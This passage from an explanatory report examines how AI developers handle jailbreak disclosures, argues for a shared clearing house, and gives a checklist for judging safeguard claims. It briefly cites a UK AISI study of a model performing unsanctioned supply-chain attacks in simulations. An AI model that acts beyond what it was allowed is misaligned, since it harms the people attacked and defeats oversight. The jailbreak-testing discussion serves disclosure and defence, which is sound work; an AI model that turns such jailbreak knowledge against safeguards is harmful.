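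Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 avoids several of these problems, but it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made the programme more open because of pressure after the Fable 5 suspension, and they want similar terms in programmes covering other dangers.

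Google instead relies on reporting tools inside its products. It says a disclosure programme isn't the right solution because jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's tools and found a way to flag a single bad answer but no way to describe a jailbreak method. Google may be right that lasting repairs take time, but it can't begin them until someone tells it about the problem.

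OpenAI has promised some improvements without answering the essay directly. In September, it said that a rapid-response team would investigate new findings around the clock and that it was working with other companies on a common rating system. The Frontier Model Forum's framework has since provided a first version of such a system. The rapid-response team does not replace a published record of how long repairs take.

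Some secrecy is sensible because criminals can use a working jailbreak as soon as it becomes public. Researchers who find software flaws traditionally wait a few months before publishing, partly because users have to install the patch. A developer can update its hosted model for everyone at once, so a shorter wait may be enough. But if the developer has blocked only the specific attack, publishing the details may lead others to similar attacks that still work. A researcher could publish the severity and the repair time first and hold back the method until tests show that the whole class of attacks is blocked.

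Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to take over this work eventually. It would accept reports year-round, grade them by a common standard, warn every affected developer and publish figures on repair times. They point to a centre at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute that has coordinated software vulnerability disclosures since 1988, and to FLARE-AI, a tool released in July 2026 that sends reports about AI systems to that centre. A clearing house would suit universal jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. It would also hold a collection of unrepaired jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal, so it would need excellent security before it accepted any reports.

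### Judging a developer's claim

Even when a developer reports bad news honestly, it is worth asking whether outside evaluators have published their findings independently. UK AISI did so in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), describing its method, publishing a technical report and reaching a conclusion unflattering to OpenAI. AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers for these tests, so the results measure the model's behaviour and can't settle whether the safeguards stop a jailbreak.

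The checklist below applies to any claim that a model's safeguards are strong enough for release. The last column uses what OpenAI published about jailbreak testing on Astra.

| Question | A convincing answer | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders attack the final configuration? | They tested the launch version and confirmed its settings | Four firms used a special testing connection; OpenAI doesn't say whether it matched the launch version |
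| What access did testers have, and how hard did they try? | Inside information, skill and hours for each team | Grey-box access, but no hours |
| Did they measure long agentic tasks? | Completed tasks with blocking on and off | Tests used ExploitBench; no scores for the new jailbreaks |
| How much harmless work did the safeguards block? | Mistaken blocks among working defenders | Completion rates for defensive tasks, but no rate of mistaken blocks for cyber work |
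| What happened on retesting? | Results for the original attack, new variants and harmless requests | Known attacks and their variants produced no qualifying exploits; no scores for repairs to the new ones |
| Which findings remain unresolved? | A count by severity, with a reason for accepting each risk | A general warning that some universal jailbreaks probably exist |
| Did the testers publish independently? | Their own report, without the developer's control over its conclusions | Irregular and AISI published results on capability and behaviour; the jailbreak results come from OpenAI |
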